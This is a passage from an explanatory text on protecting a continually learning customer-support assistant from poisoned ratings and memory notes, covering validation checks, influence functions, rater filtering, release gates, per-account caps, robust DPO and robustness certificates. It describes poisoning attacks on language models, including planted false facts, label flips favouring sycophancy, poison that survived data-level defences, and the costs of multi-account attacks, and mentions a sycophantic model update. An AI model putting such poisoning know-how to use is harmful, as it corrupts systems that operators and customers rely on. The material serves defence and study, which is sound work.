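Learning slowly limits the harm from one night of bad data, but the system still learns from every item in the batch. Validation is meant to keep bad items out of the batch and bad checkpoints away from customers. The company behind the invented support assistant could run the checks below in order, so that the quick ones remove the obvious problems before the slower ones start. Memory notes take effect without any training, so they would need only the checks for format, duplicates and contradictions, then human approval when a mistake could be serious.

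| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Broken records, impossible values, ratings with no matching conversation | Any well-formed lie |
| Duplicates and contradictions | Copied text, notes that disagree with a help page | Reworded copies, and claims on subjects with nothing to compare |
| Each item's effect on a trusted test set | Items that make the model worse at something in the set | Harm to anything outside the set |
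| Training a shadow copy | Harm that appears only when many items act together | Behaviour that nobody tests |
| Fixed test suite before release | Sudden loss of a tested skill | Narrow changes and slow decline |
| Release to a small share of customers | Common faults that customers notice quickly | Rare faults, and faults that customers like |
| Human approval | False entries that a knowledgeable person would recognise | Anything a reviewer approves without reading |

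### Format, duplicates and contradictions

A valid rating is a whole number from 1 to 5 and belongs to a conversation that the same customer held. Checking for this takes very little computation and rejects ratings that a program submits for conversations that never took place. Memory notes can also be checked against limits. For example, a rule that no refund period exceeds 60 days would block the group's claim of 90 days, but the group could get past it by claiming 50.

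Fifty accounts that post the same sentence within an hour probably have one author. But a language model can reword a sentence 50 times at almost no cost, so a check for identical text can miss coordinated posts. Honest reports can also look coordinated, because 50 customers with leaking kettles will write much the same thing. The company could therefore count near-identical reports as one until somebody has reviewed them, rather than delete them. A note that contradicts a help page is a reason to check both, because the page may be out of date.

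Removing raters who contradict themselves or each other is risky because it can change what a model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human ratings used to train language models. Dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts may be better, since some of the inconsistent answers probably reflected no real opinion.

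Raters can agree on a wrong label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls it plausible that shared working conditions push paid raters towards the same errors. If they do, 20 matching labels are weaker evidence than they would be if the raters' errors were independent.

### Reject on negative impact

A more direct test is to measure what an item does to the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed this in 2008 for SpamBayes, a filter that learned from emails marked as spam or legitimate. They called the method "reject on negative impact", and it handles each new email as follows:

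1. Draw a random sample of 20 stored emails for training and a sample of 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and a second on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many of the 50 test emails each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more pairs of samples and average the difference.
5. Reject the new email if adding it makes the filter clearly worse.

The researchers wanted to stop an attack that used spam full of everyday words. A filter trained on this spam counted those words as signs of spam, so it sent legitimate email to the spam folder. Poisoning 1% of the training messages made the filter useless. The researchers tested their defence on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven variants of the attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Training on any attack email lowered the number of legitimate emails that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly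 25 in a test sample. No ordinary spam email lowered it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught every attack email and flagged no ordinary spam.

The defence failed against a narrower attack. Suppose a contractor wants to stop a client from seeing a rival's bid, and sends the client spam that contains the rival's name and products. The attack affects only one future email, and the test sample contains nothing like that email, so the score barely changes. Nelson and colleagues found that their method couldn't tell these attack emails from ordinary spam. They also called their successful results preliminary because the samples were small.

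The original procedure doesn't carry over to large models. Each new email made up one twenty-first of its training set, so its effect was easy to see. But the effect of one rating on a model with billions of weights would be too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs. The procedure would also be far too slow, because testing the assistant's 1,000 new ratings each day would take 5,000 extra training runs, even if every test used the same five starting models.

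#### Estimating the effect without retraining

Researchers now estimate an item's effect with influence functions, which need only one trained model. For item i, the estimate is

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on the item, meaning how that error changes as each weight changes, and g is the same gradient for the trusted test set. H is the matrix describing how the training error curves around the current weights. If the influence is positive, counting the item more heavily in training would raise the error on the trusted set.

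H has a row and a column for every weight that training adjusts, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) approximates it and compresses each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 items, the compression took 11.1 hours and the scoring another 92 seconds. At that rate, a day's 1,000 new ratings for the support assistant would take about seven minutes.

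They tested the method on a language model with 8 billion weights, trained as a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. In one test they altered 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Given one altered and one unaltered label, the method ranked the altered one as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would get 50%, and the other scoring methods got about 60%. The method also caught more altered labels than GPT-4o at the same rate of false alarms.

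People also checked the 100 labels that the method rated most harmful in an unaltered public dataset, and judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. They judged 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The method is therefore good at finding errors, but deleting all 100 labels it flagged would also have removed 38 correct ones. Most of the errors may have nothing to do with an attack. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the preference data used to train language models is noisy.

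A trusted set of 50 examples was enough in these experiments, and most companies could put together that many. But the examples have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. If the support assistant's trusted set was written before the kettle went on sale, it would work least well on ratings about the kettle.

Developers can also check whether new data would shift the model's character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Before training, developers can measure how far a dataset would push the model along one of these patterns, and VentureBeat reports that this measure predicts the later change in behaviour well. According to InfoQ (2025), it caught training examples that had looked harmless to people and had passed a language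 model judge. The support company could use it to catch a batch that rewards flattery, but not one that contains a false refund period.

Checks on the data can't be the only defence. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of poison that survived all 11 data-level defences tried against it, though audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

### Judging the people who give feedback

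An operator can learn more from several suspicious labels by the same person than from one. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this by training a small model on users' labels to recognise abusive messages. They simulated "helpers", who labelled messages correctly, and several kinds of "troll". In the simulations that included trolls, they made up half the users. Each user supplied about ten labels.

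To find bad labels, they split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part and had it predict the labels in the part left out. They could then remove each label that disagreed with the prediction, or every label from a user whose labels disagreed too often. The most successful method dropped the worst users entirely and then removed suspicious labels from everyone else. The table gives the error rate of the final model.

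| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls, who reverse 80% of labels | Half trolls, who mark subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove single labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove users, then single labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal, for comparison | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering raises the error only from 4% to 5% when everyone is honest, and it removes most of the damage from trolls who reverse labels. But every filter in the table made the results worse against trolls who submitted only subtle abuse and marked all of it as safe. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the model had no basis for detecting the false labels. The assistant would have the same problem if only dishonest people rated its answers about the new kettle.

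They also tried a softer version on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. This version combines each message's score with its author's average score, and it identified poor messages better than scoring each message alone. The support company may gain less, because most of its customers rate only one conversation. There would also be little to average if an attacker submitted two ratings from each of 50 accounts.

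#### Reading what customers mean

Honest people also give misleading feedback, often out of politeness. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that trained every night on the day's successful attempts at a task. A separate frozen model classified each attempt as successful or not based on the user's reaction. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp's employer funded the work.

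In a simulated online shop, the models started with a test score of 13 out of 100. Models trained on the true outcomes reached about 62 within a week. One version of the reader counted polite goodbyes as approval, such as when a customer found nothing but thanked the assistant for trying. In three of the five runs with this version, the model trained on between one and three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

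Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite goodbyes and complaints, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer real approvals, 59% instead of 70%. It had an advantage, since its instructions included an example almost identical to the reaction that the earlier version had misread. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of what they learned from was correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why. Each run learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models that saw true outcomes. A filter strict enough to keep out failures may therefore also leave too little to learn from.

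Better reading can't help when customers don't know the outcome. In a second test, simulated customers asked for changes to flights and orders but couldn't see the database where the changes should have appeared. They sincerely thanked the model after failures, and 80% of the attempts that the reader accepted had failed. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. A customer of the support assistant may also give five stars for a promised refund that never arrives. The company could hold such ratings until its payment records show the refund.

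Even an informed and sincere user may approve of the wrong thing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules.

### How many warnings are right

Suppose 5 of the assistant's 1,000 daily ratings are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of poisoned ratings while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 4.75 poisoned ratings and 9.95 honest ones a day, so only about a third of the flagged ratings are poisoned. This happens despite the filter's low error rates because honest ratings outnumber poisoned ones by 199 to 1.

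The error rate also depends on what customers are talking about. Kongsilp set an early version of the reader to accept at most 3% of negative reactions as positive. When the reader was retrained without one kind of task and then tested on it, it accepted between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative reactions, depending on the task. If the kettle's launch brings unfamiliar words and complaints, the support company's filter might flag 10% of honest ratings instead of 1%. Fewer than one flag in twenty would then be correct.

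| | Ordinary day | Kettle launch | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ratings | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Poisoned ratings flagged | 4.75 | 4.75 | 95 |
| Honest ratings flagged | 10 | 99.5 | 9 |
| Total flags | About 15 | About 104 | 104 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 4.6% | 91% |

The launch and the large attack produce the same number of flags, so an operator who sees flags jump from 15 to 104 can't tell from the count whether to block the flagged ratings or let them through. A rule that always blocks them would remove about 100 honest ratings during the launch, many of them about the product that the assistant most needs to learn about. A rule that always lets them through would add 95 more poisoned ratings to the batch during the attack.

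The operator should hold flagged ratings back from that night's update without deleting them, and have someone read a sample. On an ordinary day, one person can read all 15. On a day with 104, reading ten chosen at random will usually be enough to tell the attack from the launch, since about nine of the ten would be poisoned in the attack and probably none or one in the launch. A reader can't always recognise a poisoned rating from its text, so they should also see the full conversation, the age of the account and any company record relevant to the claim.

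If most of the flagged ratings turn out to be honest, the operator can recalibrate the filter using kettle ratings that staff have checked. It should relax the filter only for the kettle, because an attacker could otherwise use the launch as cover for false ratings about refunds. The held ratings can then go through a second check that relies on different evidence. If that check catches 90% of poisoned ratings and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, about nine of the 104 will still be flagged, and nearly half of those will be poisoned. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag ratings for unfamiliar words, they will flag the same honest customers.

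### Shadow copies and release gates

A shadow copy of the assistant trains on the new batch but doesn't answer customers. It can reveal the combined effect of ratings that each look harmless. The company could train one copy on the whole batch and another without the flagged ratings, then ask both the same questions. This applies the "reject on negative impact" test to a group of items, with two training runs instead of thousands. If the group is too small to make a visible difference, another copy could train repeatedly on the flagged ratings alone to exaggerate their effect.

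A release gate is a fixed set of tests that a checkpoint must pass before it reaches customers. Cursor, for example, runs test suites on each new version of its coding model, which it produces every five hours. Release gates work well against sudden collapses. Kongsilp's models were tested on held-out data each morning, and a gate on that test would have blocked the runs whose scores fell to almost nothing overnight.

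The suite should include subjects that are missing from the batch. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, one group of models learned only from conversations that had truly succeeded, roughly three quarters of which were about airlines. Their score on telephone support, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small, with three runs each, but a gate that covered only airline tasks would have missed the fall.

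#### Narrow poison

A general test suite can miss a change to one subject. Hillel and colleagues planted false facts in a model through ratings, and its scores on a short general test barely changed. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar result for RankPoison, an attack that made a model's answers noticeably longer without much effect on its other behaviour.

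The company can look for narrow changes by basing some of the test questions on each batch. If the batch contains 12 ratings about the kettle, a program can ask the old and new checkpoints 20 questions about it and show staff the answers that differ. This focuses the testing on the subjects where the model had the most opportunity to change. It won't expose a backdoor unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger.

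#### Slow drift

A gate that compares each checkpoint with the previous night's can miss a slow decline. Kongsilp's four surviving runs lost a little under one point a night between day 14 and day 60, or about 40 points in total. A rule that blocks any fall of more than three points in a night might never have stopped them. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification has a similar weakness, because it also compares neighbouring batches.

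The operator should compare each checkpoint with a fixed one from weeks earlier as well as with the last one, because a decline of one point a night is too small to see after one night but obvious after ten. Lowering the threshold to one point wouldn't work. If the assistant answers about 90% of 500 test questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard error of 1.3 points. The longer comparison should leave out questions whose correct answers have changed in the meantime, or learning the new answers will look like drift.

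#### When the trusted set is wrong

All these tests need a trusted set of correct answers, and an outdated set can keep the system from adapting. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the set, the gate will block checkpoints that have learned the new period and approve those that haven't.

Updating the set creates an unusually powerful write path. An attacker who changes the expected answer to 90 days can get honest ratings rejected and false ones approved, without submitting any ratings. The company should store the set apart from the training data, give the assistant no access to it and require two people to approve each change. Every question about a policy should name the help page it depends on, so that an edit to the page prompts a review of the question. The expected answer should not change automatically, though that would be more convenient,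 because anyone who corrupted the page could then corrupt the test too.

Test examples also shouldn't come from the batch being checked. In Pawlak and colleagues' image experiments, the examples reserved for testing had the same blur as the poisoned training data, so the damaged model passed the test.

### Releasing to a few customers first

Once a checkpoint passes the gate, the company can give it to 5% of customers for a day while the rest stay on the previous version. If nothing goes wrong, the next update starts from the new checkpoint, and the other 95% get it the following morning. This keeps most customers a day behind, which modestly reduces adaptability.

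The trial group would hold about 1,000 conversations a day but give only 50 ratings. If 20% of ratings are normally bad, chance will often move that share by six points in either direction. The company would probably notice if the share doubled, but not if it rose to 25%. It can learn more from measurements that cover every conversation, such as how many customers ask for a human. Even then, a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing on the first day.

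A small trial barely tests subjects that few people ask about. If 20 customers a day ask about the kettle, the trial group will include one of them on average. The company could have staff review all kettle questions for the first few days, or test the update on questions from invented customers. Neither would have caught ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025, which the people in OpenAI's small trial liked. The decision to expand a release should therefore not depend only on whether customers are pleased.

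### Human approval for stored lessons

A memory note can reach every customer within minutes, so a person should review some notes before the assistant uses them. If the assistant saves 200 notes a day and each careful review takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take ten hours. Reviewing only the 20 that concern money, physical safety, contact details or company policy would take one hour. The rest could expire after a few days unless staff renew them.

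Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* sets out an approval queue of this kind, for an AI agent that answers questions about a company's sales data:

1. A user gives an answer a thumbs-down and can add a comment.
2. The system retrieves the record of how the agent produced that answer.
3. A language model reads the comment and the record, drafts a proposed lesson and lists what it can't establish.
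4. The person responsible for the subject approves, edits or rejects the draft.
5. The system stores the approved lesson, and the agent looks it up when a similar question arrives.

In the worked example, the agent reported 11,450 orders for 2025 instead of the correct 10,891. The user wrote only that the count looked too high. The language model flagged test orders as a possible cause and left the question for the person in charge, who confirmed that they should be excluded. A different user later asked about the first half of 2026 and got a correct answer. With three approved lessons, the agent's accuracy on 33 new questions rose from 48% to 100%.

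This was a vendor's demonstration on synthetic data, and it didn't include an attacker. The design is still useful against tampering, because a user's complaint can start an inquiry but doesn't become the stored lesson. A false claim of a 90-day refund period would reach the reviewer as a question about the refund period, which she can answer from the policy. But the drafting model reads the user's words, so an attacker may be able to influence how it frames the question.

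The queue fails if reviewers approve by habit, which is likely when nearly every draft they see is fine. Leaving the reviewer a question to answer probably helps, since it takes more thought than pressing a button. Ju and colleagues used a stronger safeguard with the paid workers who judged their chatbot messages. They mixed in a conversation whose answer they already knew, and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

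The support company could put one false note into each reviewer's queue every day and list it in a separate record so that it can't reach the live store. A reviewer who notices only half of all false notes has about a 3% chance of catching five in a row, so a working week is enough to expose serious inattention. When someone misses one, a colleague should recheck everything that person has approved since they last caught one.

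## Limiting how much any source can change the system

Some false data will get past every check, so the operator also has to limit the harm it can do. Hillel and colleagues changed a model's answers with 200 false ratings out of 2,000. The invented support assistant also trains on batches of 2,000, and without a cap on ratings per account, one account could submit all 200 false ones. The operator doesn't need to know which ratings are false to apply a cap, but it also limits honest customers.

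The operator can set five separate limits:

- **Contributions per account:** how many ratings or notes one account can add in a given period.
- **Total weight per source:** how much of a batch can come from accounts that appear to belong together.
- **Influence per training item:** how hard a single rating can push the weights.
- **Size of each update:** how far one night's training can move the model.
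- **Waiting time:** how long the company holds new data before the system learns from them.

### Contributions per account

The cap should be just above the number of ratings honest customers normally give. If 99% of the customers who rate give three ratings a day or fewer, a cap of three a day discards very little. Each account can then add at most six ratings to a two-day batch, so an attacker who needs 200 ratings has to control 34 accounts instead of one.

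How much of an obstacle that is depends on how hard it is to open an account. The prices below are invented, so the company should find out what accounts on its own service cost to create or buy.

| What an account requires | Assumed price of one | No cap (1 account) | Three ratings a day (34 accounts) | One rating per batch (200 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email address | $0.05 | $0.05 | $1.70 | $10 |
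| A phone number | $1 | $1 | $34 | $200 |
| A completed purchase | $20 | $20 | $680 | $4,000 |

Tightening the cap from three ratings a day to one per batch makes the attack about six times as expensive, but it also discards honest customers' second and third ratings. Requiring a purchase instead of an email address makes the attack 400 times as expensive under either cap. Without an identity check, an attacker can get around a cap by writing a short program.

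Checking for purchases also has flaws. An attacker can buy 34 cheap items and return them, so the company should count ratings only after the return period ends. Stolen accounts come with a genuine purchase history. The check also shuts out honest people, such as anyone who got the kettle as a present.

Planning around 200 is also unsafe, because 100 false ratings were enough in one of Hillel's tests, and those would take only 17 accounts. On the new kettle's first day, the assistant receives only 12 ratings about it, and four accounts could supply ten of them.

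### Total weight per source

Those 34 accounts may share a payment card, a delivery address or a device. The company can treat accounts with such a link as one source and cap their combined share of the batch. Suppose a source supplies n ratings, everyone else supplies H, and no source may exceed a share q. Each of the source's ratings then gets the weight

w = qH / ((1 − q)n)

whenever this is below 1. If one source supplies 100 ratings, everyone else supplies 1,900 and the cap is 2%, then w is 0.39, and the 100 ratings count as about 39.

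The company should also apply a separate, looser cap to each subject, because a source with 0.5% of the batch can still have most of the ratings about the kettle. A cap of 20% per subject requires at least five sources. If 10 of the first 12 ratings come from one source, there are at most three sources, so the assistant should not learn anything about the kettle from ratings yet. Once the cap is met, a single dishonest source has at most 20% of the weight, and the limit that Kloft and Laskov derived for its influence drops from 5 to 0.25.

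A cap on each source's influence works only as well as the system can group the accounts that belong to the same source. Links that cost money to vary, such as payment cards, are better evidence for grouping than network addresses, because attackers can easily change addresses and unrelated honest users often share them. For example, 3,000 people at a hospital may share one address. A shared address is therefore a good reason to review the accounts, but not to reduce their weight automatically.

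### Influence per training item

Each rating changes the model's weights through its gradient, and clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set length C. If 200 of 2,000 ratings are false, they can then contribute at most 0.1 × C to the average gradient. The company could choose C so that 90% of the ratings staff have checked produce gradients shorter than C. Clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, so modest gradients from 200 false ratings still add up if they point the same way.

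Robust losses go further by changing the training formula so that some items count for less. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proposed two defences against the label swaps they had earlier studied from the attacker's side. Both are for DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, and rely on the same simplified model, in which swapping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. That amount depends only on how different the two answers are, so a defender can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight.

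Suppose an attacker swaps at most K of N labels, and δ is the largest possible shift among the pairs that Trim-K keeps. The swaps that survive can then move the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), which is 0.067 when N = 2,000, K = 200 and δ = 0.6. But deleting 200 pairs also changes what the model learns from honest data, and the full guarantee has to include this. The defender can calculate an upper limit on the total from the answers alone. This limit is never smaller than the matching limit for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K largest shifts divided by N, so it doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing.

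In their experiments, Yang and colleagues swapped 48,000 of 160,000 labels in several ways and measured how far each trained model's preferences were from those of a model trained on clean data. Lower numbers in the table are better. The "penalty" discourages training from moving the model away from its starting point.

| Training method | No swaps | Random swaps | Swaps with the largest shifts | Swaps aimed at a target chosen by the attacker |
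|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| An existing correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The correction for random errors did best against random swaps, but under the targeted attack its error was nearly four times as large as with no defence. Trim-K alone also did slightly worse than ordinary DPO under that attack, because it deleted only 42% of the swapped pairs. Most of the improvement against the attack came from the penalty, which limits the size of the update rather than the influence of single items.

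Defences can also do more damage than the attack would. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 5% of labels swapped, every method that used the penalty ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. The defender also has to guess K. When no labels had been swapped but the defender assumed 48,000 swaps, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

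This guarantee doesn't carry over to the support assistant. It covers only the simplified model, which in the main test had 384 weights on top of a small fixed text encoder, and only an attacker who can swap labels but not write new conversations. A robust loss that works well against careless raters may help a deliberate attacker, so it makes sense to test one against several kinds of false rating before adopting it.

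### Size of each update

To set this limit, the company can measure how much the model changes in 30 nightly updates on data that staff have checked, then set the limit slightly above the largest change. If an update exceeds the limit, the assistant stays on the old checkpoint until someone has looked at the batch. The company should measure changes in answers as well as in weights, since a small change in the weights can sometimes alter an answer completely. For example, it can count how many of 500 fixed questions get a different answer after the update.

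Someone who stays just below the nightly limit can still move the model up to 30 times that limit in a month. As with test scores, the company therefore also needs to limit the total change since a fixed checkpoint, and staff should move to a newer checkpoint only after a review. If the total limit equals ten ordinary nights' movement, a steady push in one direction reaches it in under two weeks, while changes that partly cancel out take much longer. A busy product launch could also reach the limit, and the company would then lose a day or so of learning during the review.

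### Waiting time

Holding data back helps only if bad data is exposed or removed in the meantime, as with Wikipedia snapshots, where moderators keep removing vandalism. For the support assistant, fraud staff may close fake accounts, or a customer who gave five stars may return to complain.

The company can set the wait based on how quickly it has found fake accounts in the past. If it finds 80% of them within a week, an attacker who wants 34 accounts to survive a week's wait has to open about 170. At $20 each, the attacker's cost rises from $680 to $3,400. This assumes that staff catch each account independently of the others. Accounts created by the same program tend to have the same flaws, so staff may well catch all of them or none.

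A week's wait delays everything the assistant learns from ratings by a week, which is a serious drawback for subjects that change quickly. A fairer arrangement is to vary the wait by account age, so that ratings from a five-year-old account count the next day and those from a brand-new account count after a week.

### A guarantee against attackers who adapt

Attackers can watch how the assistant responds and adjust what they send. Most proofs about data poisoning instead assume that someone alters the dataset once, before training starts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated a limit on the damage from an attacker who sees the model after every update and then chooses the next false item.

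The calculation uses these quantities:

- **θ** is what the system has learned so far, such as its weights or an estimate.
- **ε** is the chance that any new item comes from the attacker. All other items come from honest data whose distribution never changes.
- **The allowed set** contains every item the attacker could send without being filtered out.
- **ℓ(θ)** is the harm done while the system is in state θ, such as its squared error.

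The proof also needs a function λ that gives every state a number. Suppose that, for every state and every item the attacker could choose,

ℓ(θ) + (expected λ after the next update) − λ(θ) ≤ c

Adding this up over many updates cancels the λ terms, because each update starts in the state where the previous one ended. The harm averaged over a long run therefore can't exceed c, which is the certificate. Any suitable λ gives a valid certificate, so Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for one that makes c as small as possible.

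For example, the assistant might estimate delivery times with a running average (a = 0.1) that it updates after every customer report. Delivery takes 4 days, honest reports vary with a standard deviation of 2 days, and 10% of reports come from an attacker who can claim anything within 10 days of the truth. The best quadratic function gives c = 2.08, so the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at most 1.44 days. An attacker who claimed 14 days every time would cause a typical error of 1.29 days, so adapting to the estimate can't gain the attacker much here.

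| Change to the settings | Limit on the typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.44 days |
| Learn ten times more slowly (a = 0.01) | 1.06 days |
| Cut the attacker's share from 10% to 5% | 0.96 days |
| Reject reports more than 5 days from the truth | 0.85 days |

Slower learning helps least here, because a persistent attacker with 10% of the reports shifts a running average by a full day at any learning speed. Caps on accounts and sources reduce ε, the attacker's share of reports, and range checks and clipping shrink the set of allowed values. An operator can use a calculation like this to see which limit is worth tightening.

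As the last row of the table also shows, a filter that rejects reports above 9 days would reject every honest customer's report if the courier really slowed to 14. The proof assumes that honest data never change, so the certificate measures integrity but not adaptability. It also limits only the long-run average, so the system could still give very bad answers for a short time.

Bose and colleagues computed certificates for estimating averages, for linear classifiers on three image collections with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and for a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find an answer from text reduced to about 30 numbers. The attacks they tried always did less harm than the certificate allowed, and some choices of learning speed and penalty were much more vulnerable than others. They leave deep learning to future work. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic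 data poisoning*, a summary for practitioners, is more optimistic and presents the framework as able to protect the reward models used in reinforcement learning, though the evidence for that so far is the linear model of helpfulness.

### A guarantee from counting votes

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, get a guarantee for real language models by using very little information from the data. Their method, BBoxER, makes a small random change to a model, compares the two versions on the whole dataset, records only which one does better, and uses that result to choose the next change. It never computes a gradient. In the version they analyse for poisoning, s people vote on each pair of models and the majority wins.

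If an attacker can alter m votes in each of b comparisons, the stated limit on the chance that the final model changes at all is

(2m + 1) × b / √(2πs)

An attacker with m votes can reverse a result only if the honest count was within m votes of a tie. There are 2m + 1 such counts. The proof bounds the chance that the attacker can reverse any result by multiplying this number by the largest probability of any one count, then by the number of comparisons. It assumes that honest people vote independently.

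For the support assistant, suppose 2,000 customers vote in a single comparison and the attacker has one account, which the cap limits to six votes. The formula gives 13/112, or about 12%. With ten comparisons it gives 116%, which is no guarantee.

The formula also seems to be too low by a factor of about two. The proof takes 1/√(2πs) as the largest chance of any exact count. But with two voters who are each equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a 1–1 tie is 50%, while that expression gives 28%. For large s, the correct value is close to 2/√(2πs). With this correction, the chance for one comparison is about 23%. Keeping it to 10% over ten comparisons would take roughly 1.1 million votes per comparison, or three years of the assistant's ratings.

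The guarantee is meaningless at the settings used in the method's experiments. Labiad and colleagues trained on 7,473 maths problems, mostly with 150 or more comparisons. Even if an attacker altered only one result per comparison, the published formula would give a bound of 208%, which rules nothing out because it exceeds 100%.

The method may be harder to manipulate than these numbers suggest, because they apply only when honest voters are evenly split. If 1,200 of 2,000 customers prefer one version, an attacker has to switch more than 200 votes to make it lose. Close votes are probably common, though, because the candidates are small variations on one model. But reversing a close vote may do little harm, since customers liked both versions about equally.

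Limiting a source's influence also makes the system less adaptable. A comparison with two possible results gives the model at most one bit of information, so 150 comparisons can lead to no more than 2¹⁵⁰ different models. In one test, 150 comparisons raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on new maths problems from 80.0% to 82.9%, but an 8-billion-weight model's score rose only from 77.3% to 77.8%. The support assistant could use such votes to choose between two styles of explanation, but it could hardly learn from them that a kettle leaks, because a random change to the weights would first have to make it state that fact.

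### Who loses influence

Uniform limits affect some people more than others. Suppose a repair technician rates 30 conversations a day and spots errors that ordinary customers miss. A cap of three ratings a day discards nine tenths of that work. Customers who use screen readers may supply only 20 of the 2,000 ratings, and if their needs are unusual, clipping is most likely to weaken their ratings. Trim-K has a similar bias because it deletes the pairs whose answers differ most, and the model may learn the most from those comparisons.

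The company can give verified experts a higher cap, but this makes their accounts better targets. If technicians may submit 30 ratings a day, four stolen technician accounts can supply the 200 ratings that would otherwise take 34 ordinary accounts. The higher cap should therefore apply only to subjects the technician knows about and require a stronger login. The company can also reserve a minimum weight in each batch for small groups, but it has to verify membership, or attackers will claim to belong. Verification may mean asking customers about a disability, and some will reasonably refuse to answer. The company can avoid asking by paying a panel of screen-reader users to review answers, and a panel is also harder to infiltrate.

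A patient attacker can use the 34 accounts to submit three false ratings each per day indefinitely without breaking the cap. The attacker can also submit honest ratings for six months to earn a shorter wait or a higher limit, and then switch to false ones. A cap over a longer period makes a sustained attack more expensive. If each account may submit only 20 ratings in 90 days, an attacker who wants 100 false ratings a day throughout needs 450 accounts to submit the 9,000 ratings. At $20 each, the accounts cost $9,000 instead of $680. Few honest customers contact a support desk 20 times in three months, so this cap probably reduces adaptability less than a tighter daily cap would.

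### An emergency route

Suppose three customers report on the same morning that the new kettle has caught fire. If the assistant had to wait a week before using their reports, it would keep telling people how to descale a dangerous product. The company needs a faster route for cases like this, with stronger checks on who can use it and tight restrictions on what it can change.

For the support assistant, the route could work like this:

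1. A program looks for reports of fire, injury or fraud and alerts the member of staff on duty. It doesn't change the assistant's answers itself.
2. That person looks up the purchases, phones the customers and proposes an action.
3. A second person, from another department, approves it. Both sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough.
4. The assistant shows a warning written in advance, or passes every question about the product to staff.
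5. The action expires after 48 hours unless two people approve it again.

The route should not be able to change refund rules, payment details, ratings or weights, and it should leave the ordinary limits in place. Otherwise an attacker could stage an emergency to get the limits lifted, and then submit the false ratings that the limits had been keeping out.

The emergency route is cheaper to attack than the ordinary one. A competitor who wants a warning placed on the kettle can buy three for $60 and report three fires, whereas 200 ratings would cost $680. The calls in the second step are meant to catch false reports, but a prepared liar may get through one, so staff should also phone a few buyers picked at random and check with the manufacturer. If they can't settle the matter quickly, they can limit the warning to a statement that the company is investigating reports. False warnings still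 do harm, because they reduce sales and lead customers to ignore the next one.

An attacker might instead send 200 false alarms a day, hoping that staff will miss a real one or approve actions without reading the reports. Reviewing reports from verified buyers first helps, but the company shouldn't discard the rest, since a person whose kitchen burned may have received the kettle as a gift. Someone may also phone the duty desk, claim to be a director and demand an immediate change. Staff should hang up and call back on a number they already have, and the change should still require the second approval, whatever the caller's rank.

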